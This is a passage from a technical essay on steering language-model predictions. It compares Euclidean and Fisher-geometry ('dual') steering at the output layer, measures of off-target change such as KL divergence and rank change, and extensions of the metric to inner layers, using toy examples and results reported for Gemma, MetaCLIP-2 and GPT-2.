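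The softmax formula suggests why this didn't show up in natural contexts. A pair's log-odds are linear in λ whether or not λ comes from natural text, so the output layer works the same way under steering. In natural contexts, however, a high score tends to come with other features that also favour the target words. A probe can use those features successfully as long as they occur together. Steering changes the score without necessarily changing the other features in the usual way, so the same score can then correspond to a different concept probability, as in the toy table. The final normalisation adds to the difference because it keeps natural context vectors on an ellipsoid that an edited λ can leave.

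### What the failure costs each view

The information geometry of the output layer still holds when a probe is inexact, because the formulas for φ, H and the KL divergence don't depend on any probe. The guarantee for steering, however, becomes weaker. Dual steering minimizes the overall change in the prediction among all context vectors with a chosen probe score. If the probe is exact, these vectors all have the same concept probability, so the minimization can only reduce off-target change. If the probe is inexact, it can also reduce the overall change by choosing a vector whose concept probability has moved less. This may be why the dual steering paths fell short of natural contexts with the same score.

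The fixed inner product depends less on the assumption. It is used to describe the log-odds of token pairs, so it doesn't require a probe that predicts the total probability of female words. But its definition still requires the pairs' differences to be parallel, and deviations from parallel cause their own errors. In the toy vocabulary, a vertical step in λ changes the odds of queen over king but not the odds of mother over father, so whether the step is neutral towards gender depends on the pair. A fixed inner product can measure the angle between two chosen directions, but it can't remove this dependence on the pair.

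If only coordinate-free properties count, the kind of probe matters. A dual mean difference gives the same scores in every equivalent model, so if contexts with equal scores have different concept probabilities, that is a fact about the model's predictions. When a primal mean difference is used as a probe, which contexts get equal scores depends on the coordinates. Its failure in Gemma could therefore be partly a result of the coordinates that training happened to produce.

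### What would show that a probe is adequate

A direct test of whether one direction can read a concept would hold the probe's score fixed, vary λ in other directions and record how much the logit of the concept probability changes. High accuracy on held-out contexts isn't enough, since both mean differences already achieve it. At the output layer the test needs no new text, because the softmax formula gives the concept probability for any λ. The test should include contexts in which the concept is undecided, and the vectors that steering reaches.

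How much variation is acceptable depends on how the probe is used. If the concept probability is 0.5, changing the logit by 0.1 moves the probability by 0.025, while changing it by 2 moves the probability to 0.12 or 0.88. A probe with the larger error may still sort clear cases correctly, but an engineer can't use it to measure how far steering has changed the concept.

The individual pairs also need checking, because errors in different pairs can cancel in the total. One could build the probe from some pairs and measure the log-odds of others along the same paths. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) provides related evidence for displacements. It found that steering worked better on datasets where the individual differences between activations pointed in similar directions. In the least steerable datasets, the differences were widely scattered, and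 some were at right angles to the steering vector.

Park and colleagues tried only two mean differences as probes for Gemma, so their experiments do not show whether those probes were poor or whether no single direction can read the concept. A further experiment could fit β directly to the logit of the concept probability, using both natural and steered context vectors, and test it on new paths. If the error nearly disappeared, the mean differences would have been poor probes. If it remained large even for the best β, reading the concept would require several directions or a probe that changes with the prediction.

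## How to judge whether steering worked

Part of the dispute over geometry is about how to measure success. Two researchers can apply the same step to the same context vector and disagree about whether it worked because they measure different things. In the 2024 paper, Park and colleagues tracked the log-odds of chosen word pairs, and by that measure their gender direction worked almost perfectly. In the 2026 paper, Park and colleagues tracked probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and by that measure a step that gets the log-odds right can still fail.

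### Logit differences

Log-odds suit a fixed inner product because a given step in λ changes them by the same amount in every context. They also work as a measure when the concept's words are unlikely, because "queen" still has definite odds over "king" even if the next token is almost certainly a digit.

A few log-odds describe very little of a prediction. The 2024 steering plots show only two, "queen" against "king" and "King" against "king". LLaMA-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so each prediction involves 31,999 log-odds relative to "king".

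The log-odds between two tokens don't measure how steering changes the probability of other tokens. In the toy example, moving λ from (−2, 1) to (0, 1), (0, 2.325) or (0, −1) makes mother and father equally likely, so all three steps get the same score on the log-odds of mother over father. But the probability of friend stays at 4.7% in the step to (0, 2.325), while it rises to 15.5% at (0, 1) and to 57.6% at (0, −1), where friend is the most likely token.

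Park and colleagues add that the size of a logit difference does not reliably indicate how much the probability changes. Raising the log-odds of the female word over the male word by 2 increases its share of the pair's probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but only from 0.98 to 0.998, or from 0.0001 to 0.0007.

### Measures built on probabilities

The 2026 paper uses one measure for the target concept and three for everything else. The measure for the target concept is the concept probability, which is the target words' share of the pairs' total probability. For a single pair, this is the log-odds put through σ, so it also ignores words outside the pair. At λ = (2, −5), for example, mother has a probability of only 0.047 and friend has 0.95, yet the concept probability is 0.98, which would suggest that steering worked.

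The simplest of the other three is the total mass on the pairs, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the base and target words. It falls when steering moves probability to unrelated tokens.

The second is the KL divergence of the off-target distribution, in which each pair counts as one block:

off-target KL = Σ P₀(z) log [P₀(z) / P(z)]

Here z runs over the blocks and the unrelated tokens, P₀ is the prediction before steering and P is the prediction after it. The off-target KL also rises when probability moves from one pair to another. Park and colleagues use the context "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and", which the model might continue with "maintain" or "operate". If steering towards the third person moved the probability of both words to "operates", the total probability on the pairs would stay the same, but the off-target KL would rise.

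The third is the weighted rank change, where rank 1 is the most likely block or token:

rank change = Σ P₀(z) |1/rank(z) − 1/rank₀(z)|

Because the ranks enter as reciprocals, changes near the top count most. Swapping ranks 1 and 2 changes each reciprocal by 0.5, while swapping ranks 10 and 11 changes each by 0.009. Rank change can be large even when KL is tiny. If two blocks with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 trade places, the KL is 0.0008 nats and the rank change is 0.5.

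The table gives these measures for the three points in the toy example, along with the KL of the whole prediction and a measure from FishBack, the method of Wang and colleagues.

| Measure, relative to (−2, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2.325) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-odds, mother over father | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept probability (0.018 at the start) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total mass on the pair (0.953 at the start) | 0.424 | 0.845 | 0.953 |
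| Off-target KL, nats | 0.656 | 0.059 | 0 |
| Weighted rank change | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| FishBack's off-target KL, nats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL of the whole prediction, nats | 1.231 | 0.634 | 0.575 |

The rank change at (0, 1) is zero because parent is still more likely than friend, even though friend's probability has more than tripled. The KL of the whole prediction differs across the three points, but 0.575 nats of each value come from the intended shift from father to mother. A method that minimised this total without fixing the concept change could lower it by steering less.

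Wang and colleagues remove the concept words, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and compute the KL divergence between the results before and after steering. In the toy example, friend is the only remaining token, so its rescaled probability is always 1 and the measure is zero at every λ. With more unrelated tokens, the measure is positive if steering changes their relative odds, but it stays at zero if steering multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, no matter how much probability this takes from the pairs.

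They also show how the two kinds of off-target KL are related. Let m₀ and m be the total mass on the pairs before and after steering. Then

off-target KL = KL(m₀ ‖ m) + m₀ KL_pairs + (1 − m₀) KL_rest

The first term treats the prediction as a choice between "some word from the pairs" and "some other token", so it measures the leak. KL_pairs measures how probability moves from one pair to another, for example from "maintain" to "operate". KL_rest is FishBack's measure. In the toy example, all of the 0.059 nats at (0, 1) is leak.

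Wang and colleagues say that KL_rest dominates the sum when the concept words have little of the probability, and that this holds in all their test contexts. But they also say they chose those contexts by the acceptance criterion of the 2026 protocol, which for Gemma required a probability of at least 0.7 on concept words. The weight 1 − m₀ would then be at most 0.3, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim unless they relaxed the threshold. Either way, FishBack's reported reductions in off-target KL cover only changes among the unrelated tokens.

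The 2026 measure also has a weakness, because it depends on the list of pairs. If a list for gender omitted son and daughter, a shift from son to daughter would count as off-target, even though it is the intended effect. Park and colleagues expect the rare verbs missing from their list to make little difference, which seems reasonable for verb endings. It would be harder to list everything that gender can change, including pronouns and first names.

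Park and colleagues add a small offset to the probabilities before computing the KL, to keep it stable near zero. They compute ranks only among tokens that belong to the most likely 99% at some sampled step along the path. The published figures therefore provide little information about the long tail.

All these measures depend only on output probabilities, so they have the same values in every equivalent model. None of them requires the Fisher geometry to be correct, so an advocate of the fixed inner product could use them too.

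### Comparing methods at equal concept change

A method that does nothing has an off-target KL of zero, so comparing the off-target KL of two methods is informative only when both have changed the concept by the same amount. Taking equal steps in λ doesn't ensure this, because the length of a step depends on the choice of coordinates and steps of equal length can change the concept by very different amounts.

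Checking steering at one level of change isn't enough either. Suppose we steer straight from (−2, 1) towards (2, 1), where mother is as likely as father was at the start.

| λ | Concept probability | Off-target KL, nats |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | 0.02 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.12 | 0.023 |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.059 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.023 |
| (2, 1) | 0.98 | 0 |

This path is perfect if judged only at its end. Probability leaks to "friend" only in between, and the leak is largest for an engineer who wants even odds of "father" and "mother".

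Park and colleagues plot each off-target measure against the concept probability. They divide each steering path into bins by concept probability, average the measure within each bin, and then average over contexts. They stop steering when the concept probability first reaches 0.9999, because going further usually collapses the prediction onto a single token.

Wang and colleagues compare methods at concept probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. When a step jumps over a target, they repeatedly halve the interval between the states before and after it until they find the point that meets the target. For each context, they then take the ratio of the two methods' off-target KLs. A context counts only if both methods reach the target, so a method that often fails is judged only on contexts where it succeeds. On GPT-2 Small, the number of usable cases ranged from 198 to 366, depending on the rival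 method. Interpreting these ratios therefore also requires the success rates, which the paper reports separately.

Two methods can match on concept probability and still differ in how often the model outputs a word from the pairs. The points (2, 1) and (2, −5) both have a concept probability of 0.98, but the model outputs "mother" 94% of the time at the first and 5% at the second. Any claim that two methods achieved the same change must therefore include the total probability mass on the pairs.

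### From one token to a whole response

These measures apply to concepts that a single token can express, such as verb endings or the choice between an English and a French word. Truthfulness and politeness have no list of token pairs, so their concept probability is undefined.

The measures also cover only one next-token prediction. They test whether a change is selective, but not whether anyone would want the resulting text. In the taxpayer sentence, a perfect intervention on verb⇒third-person would move all the probability of "maintain" to "maintains" and change nothing else. Its off-target KL would be zero, but the model would write "what it costs US taxpayers to build and maintains", which is ungrammatical.

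Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) judged whole responses in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering and concept detection. They steered Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters towards hundreds of concepts while the models answered ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero. They chose each method's steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

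Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average. Adding the difference between mean activations scored 0.239, compared with 0.165 for features from sparse autoencoders and 0.098 for the weights of a linear probe. Yet the probe and the mean difference detected concepts about equally well, both ranking a random positive example above a random negative one about 94% of the time. This fits the earlier distinction between directions that detect a concept and directions that shift the model's state.

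*AxBench* applied its vectors in the middle of the network, so it doesn't test the geometry of the output layer. Its score combines the intended effect with the damage, so a low score can mean that a method failed to express the concept or that it ruined the text. The separate ratings show which. The score also doesn't measure off-target change in the sense of the 2026 paper, because a response can be fluent and on topic while differing completely from what the model would otherwise have written. *AxBench* does show that a method with attractive geometry can still perform worse than adding a sentence to the prompt.

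### Divergence over a whole response

KL divergence can also cover a whole response. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* uses the chain rule for probabilities to write the divergence between the steered and original models as a sum over positions t:

KL(steered ‖ original) = Σ E[KL of the prediction at position t]

The expectation E averages over openings that the steered model writes, because steering changes the contexts in which later words are steered. Suppose the original model starts with a certain odd word 1% of the time and the steered model does so half the time. That difference adds 1.61 nats at the first position. Suppose also that steering the second word adds 3 nats after the odd word and 0.1 nats otherwise. Averaged over the steered model's openings, the second position adds 1.55 nats, for a total of 3.16. It would add only 0.13 nats if we averaged over the original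 model's openings, for a total of 1.74.

The arguments are also in the opposite order from the 2026 paper's off-target KL, where the starting prediction comes first. If steering raises an inappropriate token from 0.0001 to 0.05 and shrinks all the others in proportion, the divergence is 0.05 nats with the starting prediction first and 0.26 with the steered prediction first. Putting the steered prediction first penalises steering more heavily for promoting unlikely words, which often make steered text read badly.

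The method in *Minimally Invasive Steering* adds a separate vector u_t to the context vector at each position and adjusts these vectors to raise a reward, such as a score from a model of human preferences. Estimating the gradient of the full divergence from samples is noisy, because u_t affects every later position through the words it brings about. The method replaces the divergence with the penalty

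½ Σ u_tᵀ F_t u_t

where F_t is the output Fisher matrix, averaged over openings from the original model. For small vectors, the gradient of this penalty matches that of the full divergence to first order. Nothing guarantees that it stays accurate for large ones.

The paper tested four models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters on 500 prompts that ask for open-ended answers, and three of them on 120 programming problems. It counts the method as having the highest mean reward in six of these seven settings. One of the six, Llama-3-8B on programming, is a tie, since the method and best-of-N sampling both passed 73.3% of the tests. (Best-of-N draws many responses from the unsteered model and keeps the one with the highest reward.)

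A further test measured the divergence itself on 100 prompts, using the 1.2-billion-parameter model LFM2.5. AISP, an earlier method, tries random changes to the context vectors and weights the changes by reward.

| Method | Reward | Total length of the vectors | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best of 256, no steering | 8.89 | – | – |
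| Penalty on the full KL | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on Euclidean length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |

A vector's length is a poor guide to its effect. AISP's vectors were almost eight times as long as those found with the Fisher penalty, but their KL was only 6.4 times as large. It would have been about 60 times as large if KL grew with the square of the length. Oddly, penalising the full KL left a higher KL than penalising its approximation. The noisy gradient may be responsible, but the paper says its results don't identify the cause.

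The KL column averages over openings from the original model, as in the 1.74-nat calculation above, so it isn't the full sequence-level divergence. The paper says this and warns that the figures don't capture every change in the contexts the steered model reaches. Responses could have at most 512 tokens, so 47.5 nats averages at least 0.09 nats per token.

The reward column also reports the best of 256 responses found during the search, while the KL column describes the final vectors. Best-of-256 sampling has no KL entry, but its divergence from the sampling distribution is at most log 256, or about 5.5 nats for the whole response, because no response can become more than 256 times as likely as before. It therefore reached its reward of 8.89 with little divergence. The standard deviation of the reward across prompts was about 3, so with 100 prompts the gaps of 0.3 at the top of the table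 are weak evidence. The main experiment gives stronger evidence on the same model, with mean rewards over three runs of 9.29 for the Fisher penalty, 9.09 for AISP and 8.70 for best-of-N. But the method optimised against the same reward model that scored these responses.

Like the KL of a single prediction, sequence-level KL doesn't separate wanted from unwanted change. Making a rude answer polite requires changing many words, and every change adds to the total. An off-target version of sequence-level KL would require knowing which whole responses are counterfactuals of one another, differing only in politeness. The words "father" and "mother" are easy to pair, but a rude paragraph has many polite versions, and they differ in other ways too.

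## Straight against dual steering at the output layer

Park and colleagues proposed dual steering in the 2026 paper as a replacement for Euclidean steering, which adds the probe β to the context vector λ. Dual steering adds β to the mean unembedding φ and then finds the context vector that produces the new φ. Both methods can start from the same context with the same probe, so comparing their off-target change at equal concept probability tests whether distances between context vectors or between predictions better guide steering.

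### Why a probe is not a step in λ

A probe β gives a context vector λ the score β·λ. The context vectors with a given score form a hyperplane, which in two dimensions is a line. For father, mother and friend, the perfect probe is β = (2, 0). Mother and father are equally likely where the score is 0, which is the vertical line through the origin. The probe determines which line steering should reach but not which point on it, and friend's probability varies along the line.

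Euclidean steering moves along β, which is perpendicular to the target hyperplane, so it reaches the hyperplane at the point nearest to the start in ordinary distance. Ordinary distance depends on the model's coordinates, so the arrival point does too. Park and colleagues object to this as a type mismatch, because β can be used as a step in λ only if the geometry is Euclidean.

Adding β to φ makes more sense, because φ is an average of token vectors. If probability t moves from father to mother and nothing else changes, φ changes by t(γ_mother − γ_father), which is tβ. So φ + tβ is the mean unembedding of the prediction after this ideal edit. The output layer may be unable to produce that exact prediction, but the context vector whose mean unembedding is φ + tβ gives the closest one it can produce, measured by KL divergence with the ideal prediction as the first argument.

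### The theorem and its proof

Park and colleagues treat steering as a minimisation problem. Among all context vectors with the desired score, β·λ = c, they look for the one that changes the prediction least, as measured by KL(P₀ ‖ P_λ), where P₀ is the prediction at the starting point λ₀. The theorem first states that the solution λ̂ lies on the dual steering path:

φ(λ̂) = φ(λ₀) + tβ for some number t

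The proof uses the Bregman formula for the KL divergence:

KL(P₀ ‖ P_λ) = A(λ) − A(λ₀) − φ(λ₀)·(λ − λ₀)

The gradient of A is φ, so the gradient of the whole expression with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the minimum, no small movement within the hyperplane can lower the KL divergence, so this gradient must be perpendicular to every direction within the hyperplane. Only multiples of β are perpendicular to all of these directions, so φ(λ̂) − φ(λ₀) = tβ. Conversely, since A is convex, every point on the dual steering path minimizes the KL divergence among points with the same score.

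This minimises the total change in the prediction. To show that it also minimises off-target change, the theorem needs two assumptions. One is that the probe is exact, so that every λ with the same score has the same concept probability. The other is that the predictions are concept-factorisable, which means that each splits into a concept distribution P^W and an off-target distribution P^Z:

P(y) = P^W(w) P^Z(z) if y is the word with value w in pair z

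P(y) = P^Z(y) if y belongs to no pair

At (−2, 1), for example, P^W gives male 0.982 and female 0.018, and P^Z gives parent 0.953 and friend 0.047. Multiplying 0.982 by 0.953 gives father's probability, 0.936. Every prediction factorises when there is a single pair, but Wang and colleagues showed that with several pairs, a prediction factorises only if all the pairs have the same log-odds.

For a word in a pair, the logarithm of P₀(y)/P(y) is then the sum of a concept part and an off-target part. Averaging over the tokens, weighted by their starting probabilities, gives

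KL(P₀ ‖ P) = m₀ KL(P₀^W ‖ P^W) + KL(P₀^Z ‖ P^Z)

where m₀ is the total probability of the pairs before steering. On the hyperplane, the exact probe fixes P^W, and m₀ depends only on the starting point. The first term is therefore the same for every candidate λ, and minimising the total minimises the off-target KL. In the toy example, that constant is the 0.575 nats found earlier for the intended shift from father to mother.

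The theorem guarantees the smallest off-target change that the output layer can achieve at that score, which isn't always zero. Suppose the vocabulary also contained "boss", with the vector (0, 1), halfway between father and mother. When father and mother have equal logits, boss has the same logit, so any context vector that makes father and mother equally likely makes boss just as likely as each of them. More generally, dual steering holds the part of φ perpendicular to β fixed. In Gemma-3-4B, this fixes about 2,000 averages, which aren't enough to determine the probabilities of 262,000 tokens.

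### The two paths from father to mother

The table follows both methods from (−2, 1) to (2, 1).

| Log-odds, mother over father | Euclidean path, λ | Friend | Dual path, λ | φ on the dual path | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | (−2, 1) | 0.047 | (−2, 1) | (−0.919, 0.953) | 0.047 |
| −2 | (−1, 1) | 0.107 | (−1, 1.891) | (−0.726, 0.953) | 0.047 |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0.155 | (0, 2.325) | (0, 0.953) | 0.047 |
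| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.107 | (1, 1.891) | (0.726, 0.953) | 0.047 |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 0.047 | (2, 1) | (0.919, 0.953) | 0.047 |

Father and mother both have a second coordinate of 1 and friend has 0, so the second coordinate of φ equals the total probability of father and mother. Adding a multiple of (2, 0) to φ can't change that total, so friend stays at 4.7% throughout. In λ, the dual path is an arch that peaks at 2.325.

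The Euclidean path raises friend's probability because the logits of father and mother start far apart and become equal at the midpoint. They are 3 and −1 at (−2, 1), and both are 1 at (0, 1). Friend's logit is always 0, so its probability is lower when father's logit is 3 than when both other logits are 1. The dual path prevents this increase by raising both logits to 2.325 at the midpoint.

### Why the leak isn't an accident

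Euclidean steering also solves a minimisation problem, but with the arguments of the KL divergence swapped. From the Bregman formula,

KL(P_λ ‖ P₀) = A(λ₀) − A(λ) − φ(λ)·(λ₀ − λ)

A small change dφ in φ changes this expression by (λ − λ₀)·dφ. When β·φ is held fixed, the minimum is therefore where λ − λ₀ is a multiple of β, which is the point Euclidean steering reaches.

For factorisable predictions, the swapped divergence splits as well:

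KL(P ‖ P₀) = m KL(P^W ‖ P₀^W) + KL(P^Z ‖ P₀^Z)

This time the weight m is the pairs' total probability after steering. Park and colleagues point out that moving probability away from the pairs can now lower the total. In the toy example, the concept term for even odds is 1.325 nats. Keeping "friend" at 4.7% gives a total of 0.953 × 1.325, or 1.263 nats. The Euclidean path lets "friend" rise to 15.5%, which reduces the weighted concept term to 1.119 and adds 0.085 of off-target divergence, for a lower total of 1.204 nats.

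### Computing the dual path in small steps

The simplest method is to compute φ(λ₀) + tβ for the desired t and solve for λ, which works only if φ(λ₀) + tβ stays inside the convex hull of the unembedding vectors. The limit this puts on t isn't obvious in advance. In the toy example it is 0.936, because "father" starts with only that much probability that can be moved to "mother".

Park and colleagues therefore follow the path in small steps. A small step v in λ changes φ by Hv, where H is the output Fisher matrix, so they solve

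H(λ)v = β

Each step scales v to a fixed length, adds it to λ and recomputes H for the next step. At (−2, 1), v points along (1, 0.96). A step of length 0.5 moves λ to about (−1.64, 1.35) and lowers the probability of "friend" from 4.66% to 4.64%. The direction flattens as λ approaches the line of even odds, then turns downwards.

Confident predictions make H almost singular. If only "father" and "uncle" have noticeable probability, H contains little except the variation between those two words, and no moderate step v can move φ from father towards mother. Softmax probabilities never reach zero, so a solution exists in exact arithmetic, but v can be very long. At (−6, 8), where the probability of "father" is above 0.9999, v would be about 115,000 units long, and small rounding errors in H could change its direction completely.

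To avoid this, the algorithm adds a small multiple of the identity matrix:

(H + αI)v = β, with α = 0.005

Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue h, φ now moves by only h/(h + α) times the intended amount. The step is almost pure dual steering where h is much larger than α, and approximately the Euclidean step v = β/α where h is much smaller. At (−6, 8), α is nearly 200 times the largest entry of H, so the algorithm would start by moving almost straight along β. This movement makes the prediction less certain, and H then grows until the dual correction dominates.

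Park and colleagues observed this in their models by measuring the cosine between the actual change in φ and the probe. For dual steering, the cosine rose over the first few steps, then fell as probability concentrated on the target words. It stayed lower for Euclidean steering, whose path typically crosses the deep interior of the hull, where unrelated tokens have noticeable probability.

In the toy example, the added term with an α of 0.005 would let friend rise to about 5.3% at the midpoint instead of holding it at 4.7%. The term also makes the method depend on the coordinates again, because the identity matrix brings back the ordinary dot product. Picozzi tested the same kind of regularised step on internal vectors. The direction stayed the same to within 10⁻¹² when he transformed the added matrix along with the coordinates, but changed substantially when he reset the matrix to the identity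 in the new coordinates. Wang and colleagues suggest setting α to a fixed multiple of the median eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, which removes the dependence on overall scale but not on other changes of coordinates.

Computing H in full for Gemma would take about a trillion multiplications per step. Park and colleagues use two shortcuts. They compute H from the 20,000 most likely tokens only, and along a steering path the difference from the full matrix rounded to zero at four decimal places. That is small enough, since an error below 0.00005 is at most a hundredth of α. They then solve the equation with the conjugate gradient method, which approaches the solution in repeated rounds and needs only the product of H with a vector p:

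Hp = Σ P(y)(γ_y·p)γ_y − φ(φ·p)

This avoids building the matrix. They found 20 rounds sufficient. By a rough count, each step then takes four times as much computation as one ordinary evaluation of the output layer. Euclidean steering needs only one vector addition, however long the path is.

### The experiments on Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2

In Gemma, Park and colleagues steered verbs towards the third person, the -ing form and the past tense, and English words towards French. In MetaCLIP-2, the concepts included blue⇒red and yellow⇒green on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, and dog⇒cat and carrot⇒broccoli on photographs. They ran both steering methods with each of two probes, the primal and dual mean differences, starting from held-out contexts that expressed the concept's base value.

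Euclidean steering needs a limit, such as their stopping rule at a concept probability of 0.9999, because a large enough step favors the same tokens in every context. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves for a simplified model that, as the strength grows, the increase in probability concentrates on the tokens with the most extreme log-odds. At the output layer, those are the tokens whose vectors extend furthest along β.

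Two examples show the leak. In the sentence about what it costs US taxpayers "to build and", Euclidean steering towards the third person gave substantial probability to "to" partway along the path, while dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". When the researchers steered the caption "a photo of one cat" towards dogs, the most likely image for part of the Euclidean path was a picture containing both a cat and a dog. Dual steering went from pictures of cats to the matching pictures of dogs. The Euclidean result fits the earlier finding that straight lines in λ behave like AND, since a picture with both animals partly fits both captions.

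Across the experiments, Park and colleagues report that dual steering did better on all three off-target measures:

- It kept more probability on the counterfactual pairs at intermediate concept probabilities.
- It produced a lower off-target KL.
- It changed the ranking of the off-target tokens less.

These results appear mainly as curves against concept probability, with standard-error bands, so there is no overall figure for how much off-target change dual steering avoids. The consistency across a language model and an image model is still good evidence for its advantage. In both cases the advantage appeared mostly in the middle of the path, as in the toy example.

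The main plots use the dual mean difference for both methods, which suits dual steering by construction. A fairer comparison would use the primal mean difference for Euclidean steering.

### When Euclidean steering is good enough

Euclidean steering did much better with the primal mean difference. Park and colleagues report that for several concepts it kept the pairs' total probability roughly constant. The weight m in the swapped divergence then hardly changes, so leaking no longer lowers the total divergence, and Euclidean steering comes close to minimising the off-target KL. It could still reorder the off-target tokens considerably, so they continue to prefer dual steering.

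The earlier toy example shows why the primal mean difference, here (3, 1), helps. Its upward part raises the logits of both parents along the way, which makes up for some of what father loses. The table compares it with other directions. The third row follows a straight line in the dual method's first direction, (1, 0.96), without correcting it.

| Method, starting at (−2, 1) | Friend at even odds | Off-target KL, nats | Friend at log-odds of 4 | Off-target KL, nats |
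|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight along (2, 0) | 0.155 | 0.059 | 0.047 | 0 |
| Straight along (3, 1) | 0.086 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Straight along (1, 0.96) | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.133 |
| Dual steering with (2, 0) | 0.047 | 0 | 0.047 | 0 |

At even odds, steering straight along the mean difference removes 80% of the off-target KL, and steering straight along the dual method's first direction removes almost 90%. Further along, both lines overshoot and push the probability of "friend" too low. So for a moderate change of concept, much of the benefit of dual steering may come from choosing a better direction, and the curve may matter mainly over longer distances. Separating the two effects in Gemma would require experiments that also steer along an uncorrected first direction, like the one in the third row.

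However, the primal mean difference is the wrong kind of direction for exact dual steering. In the toy example, adding t(3, 1) to φ raises the combined probability of father and mother until it reaches 1 at about t = 0.05. Exact dual steering can go no further, although mother's probability is only 11%. In practice, the added αI lets the path continue along the edge of the hull towards mother. This may be partly why dual steering still worked with primal mean differences in the experiments.

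Park and colleagues describe another favourable case, in which the starting prediction puts almost all its probability on the counterfactual pairs and every word in the pairs has a higher dot product with β than every neutral token. A Euclidean step then raises the logits of the pairs' words relative to those of the neutral tokens, so the neutral tokens' total probability, already near zero, can only fall.

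For small steps, there is an exact condition. Wang and colleagues derive the cost of using the wrong measure of distance. At the output layer, the KL divergence of a Euclidean step, divided by that of the best step with the same change in score, is

(βᵀHβ)(βᵀH⁻¹β) / (β·β)²

The ratio is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if β is an eigenvector of H, meaning that H scales β without changing its direction. In the toy example, the ratio is exactly 1 on the line of even odds but 1.61 at (−2, 1), so a small Euclidean step there changes the prediction 61% more than necessary. A direction can also differ a lot from the best one with little extra change to the prediction if the difference lies where H is small. H is small in most directions when only a few tokens are plausible, so a steering vector with a low cosine with the dual direction doesn't necessarily do much damage.

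The theorem's assumptions don't hold exactly in trained models. Park and colleagues argue that the two methods still differ in how they move probability between pairs and neutral tokens, because this difference doesn't depend on factorisation. Their experiments support this argument, since dual steering kept its advantage in these models. The evidence for dual steering in real models is therefore mostly empirical, and the theorem gives a reason to expect it to work.

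### Evidence from other groups

The dual steering paper passed peer review at ICML 2026, and its code is public. Nobody outside the original team appears to have published a replication of the output-layer results, which cover Gemma and MetaCLIP-2.

The closest outside test is FishBack, whose formula becomes H⁻¹β at the output layer. Wang and colleagues adopted the 2026 paper's protocol but steered real models only at intermediate layers. They also ran 900 cases on synthetic softmax models, where they could calculate everything exactly. For a small change of concept, Euclidean steps produced a median of 1.8 times the KL divergence of Fisher-corrected steps. This ratio must be at least 1 for sufficiently small steps, so only its size is informative, and that depends on how the synthetic models were built. However, at the deepest GPT-2 Small layer they tested, FishBack reached only 91.2% of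 the target concept probabilities, while their Euclidean version reached all of them.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* intervenes on the context vector, and its Fisher penalty leads to a rule similar to dual steering's. If the reward rose linearly along β, the best steering vector would be a multiple of F⁻¹β, where F is the method's averaged output Fisher matrix. But F stays fixed during the search, whereas dual steering recomputes H after every step. The Fisher penalty led to higher reward than a penalty on Euclidean length, but it also changed the predictions far more, so the result doesn't show which penalty does less damage for the same effect.

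### The missing comparison with the causal inner product

In 2024, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed steering by adding a multiple of Σ_vocab⁻¹β to λ, which also gives a straight path with a fixed direction. The 2026 experiments did not include this rule. They compared dual steering with ordinary Euclidean geometry, but the causal inner product is a stronger flat alternative.

In the toy example the two flat methods coincide, because Σ_vocab⁻¹β is horizontal like β. In a trained model they can differ considerably. Σ_vocab⁻¹β already corrects for how the vocabulary is arranged, and applying it takes almost no computation once the covariance is known. If it matched dual steering on the off-target measures in Gemma, a fixed inner product would be enough for steering at the output layer. If its off-target effects were as large as those of Euclidean steering with the dual mean difference, that would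 be much stronger evidence for a geometry that changes with the prediction.

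## Whether output geometry can guide steering inside the network

Engineers rarely steer at the output layer. They usually add a vector at a middle layer, and many layers then process the changed state before it becomes a prediction. The output Fisher matrix H describes steps in λ, so it doesn't apply directly to a step at an earlier layer. To use it there, one has to know how the later layers change the step.

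### Carrying the metric back through the later layers

Call the vector at the chosen layer h. The remaining layers compute the context vector from it, so λ = f(h) for some complicated but smooth function f. A small step δ in h changes λ by approximately Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian of the later layers, a matrix that gives the rate at which each coordinate of λ changes with each coordinate of h. Putting Jδ into the formula for small KL divergences gives

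KL ≈ ½ (Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ) = ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ

The pulled-back metric G measures steps in h by how much they change the prediction. Wang and colleagues build their method, FishBack, on this matrix, and Picozzi also uses it.

The probe has to go back through the later layers as well. Its score β·λ changes by β·Jδ, which equals (Jᵀβ)·δ, so the probe at h is q = Jᵀβ. The cheapest way to raise the score by ρ is the step that minimises ½ δᵀGδ while keeping q·δ = ρ. As with dual steering, the gradient at the minimum must be a multiple of the probe, so Gδ is a multiple of q. If G is invertible,

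δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (q·G⁻¹q)

The smallest step, as measured by G, therefore points along G⁻¹Jᵀβ. At the output layer, J is the identity, so this becomes H⁻¹β, the initial direction of dual steering. Euclidean steering replaces G with the identity and moves h along q.

If J is invertible, the small step that changes the prediction least for a given change in the concept is a multiple of J⁻¹H⁻¹β. The later layers turn it into a multiple of H⁻¹β, the dual step in λ. In this idealised case, the best small step changes the prediction by the same amount whichever layer it starts from. With Euclidean steering, that amount depends on the layer, because a step along q moves λ along JJᵀβ, and J varies by layer.

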